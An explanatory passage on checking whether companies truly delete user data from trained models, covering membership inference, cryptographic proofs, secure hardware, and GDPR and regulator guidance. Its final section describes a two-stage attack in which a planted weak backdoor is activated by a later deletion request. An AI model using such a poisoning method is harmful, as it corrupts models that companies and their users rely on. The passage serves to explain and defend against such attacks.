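| Secure hardware | A special processor, and trust in its maker | The agreed program ran without interference | Attacks on the hardware |

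Of these methods, only membership inference is available to a user who has already handed over unmarked data and has no help from the company. It can also test single examples. But the user may need to know the model's design and have nearly as much computing power as the company to train the comparison models.

Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware make forged logs much harder to produce. In one system that Xue and colleagues describe, the server proves that it followed the unlearning procedure, so the verifier does not have to repeat the training. A chain of hashes prevents the server from changing its records later. Another system runs the retraining inside a protected part of an Intel processor.

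Neither technology alone stops the substituting server, because that server trains on permitted data. The proof would also have to cover how the server chose its examples, for instance by requiring a random order that the server could not influence.

A proof also covers only the computation that took place, so it cannot rule out that the company has another copy of the photographs on a different computer. Someone has to inspect the company's systems and records to check for other copies.

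### What the law asks

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" in certain cases, such as when a company no longer needs the data, processed it unlawfully, or held it only with consent that the person has since withdrawn. There are exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal claims.

The article does not mention trained models. It clearly applies to stored photographs, which a backdoor test cannot check. Whether it also applies to the model depends on whether the model contains personal data.

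The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators have to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it, either directly or through queries. If a company developed a model with unlawfully processed data, regulators can order the company to erase the data or, in some cases, the model.

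The UK's Information Commissioner's Office has taken a similar view in its guidance on AI. A company that deletes someone's training data does not have to delete the models it trained on that data, unless they contain the data or allow others to infer it.

A failed backdoor test shows that the user's examples still influence the model. It does not by itself prove a breach of the law, because a classifier can respond to a four-pixel trigger without revealing anyone's photograph. The result could still give a regulator reason to investigate, especially if the company claimed it had retrained the model.

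### Harmful backdoors and deletion requests

A malicious user can exploit the right to delete data. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) describes two-stage attacks. The attacker first contributes data that plants a backdoor too weak to be noticed, then asks the company to delete other data that had been suppressing it. When the company complies, the backdoor becomes effective.

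Checking the model before the deletion request may reveal nothing, because the backdoor barely works at that point. Checking the request may not help either, because in the version Arazzi and colleagues developed, the attacker asks to delete ordinary, unaltered examples, as an honest user would. They believe no defence can fully prevent such attacks.

This weakens one argument for private backdoors, that malicious users could plant backdoors anyway. A company that accepts both marked data and deletion requests also lets attackers time their attack. The company could sensibly scan its model for backdoors after each deletion and remove any it finds. But this could also remove an honest user's private backdoor, even if the company had kept all of that user's data.
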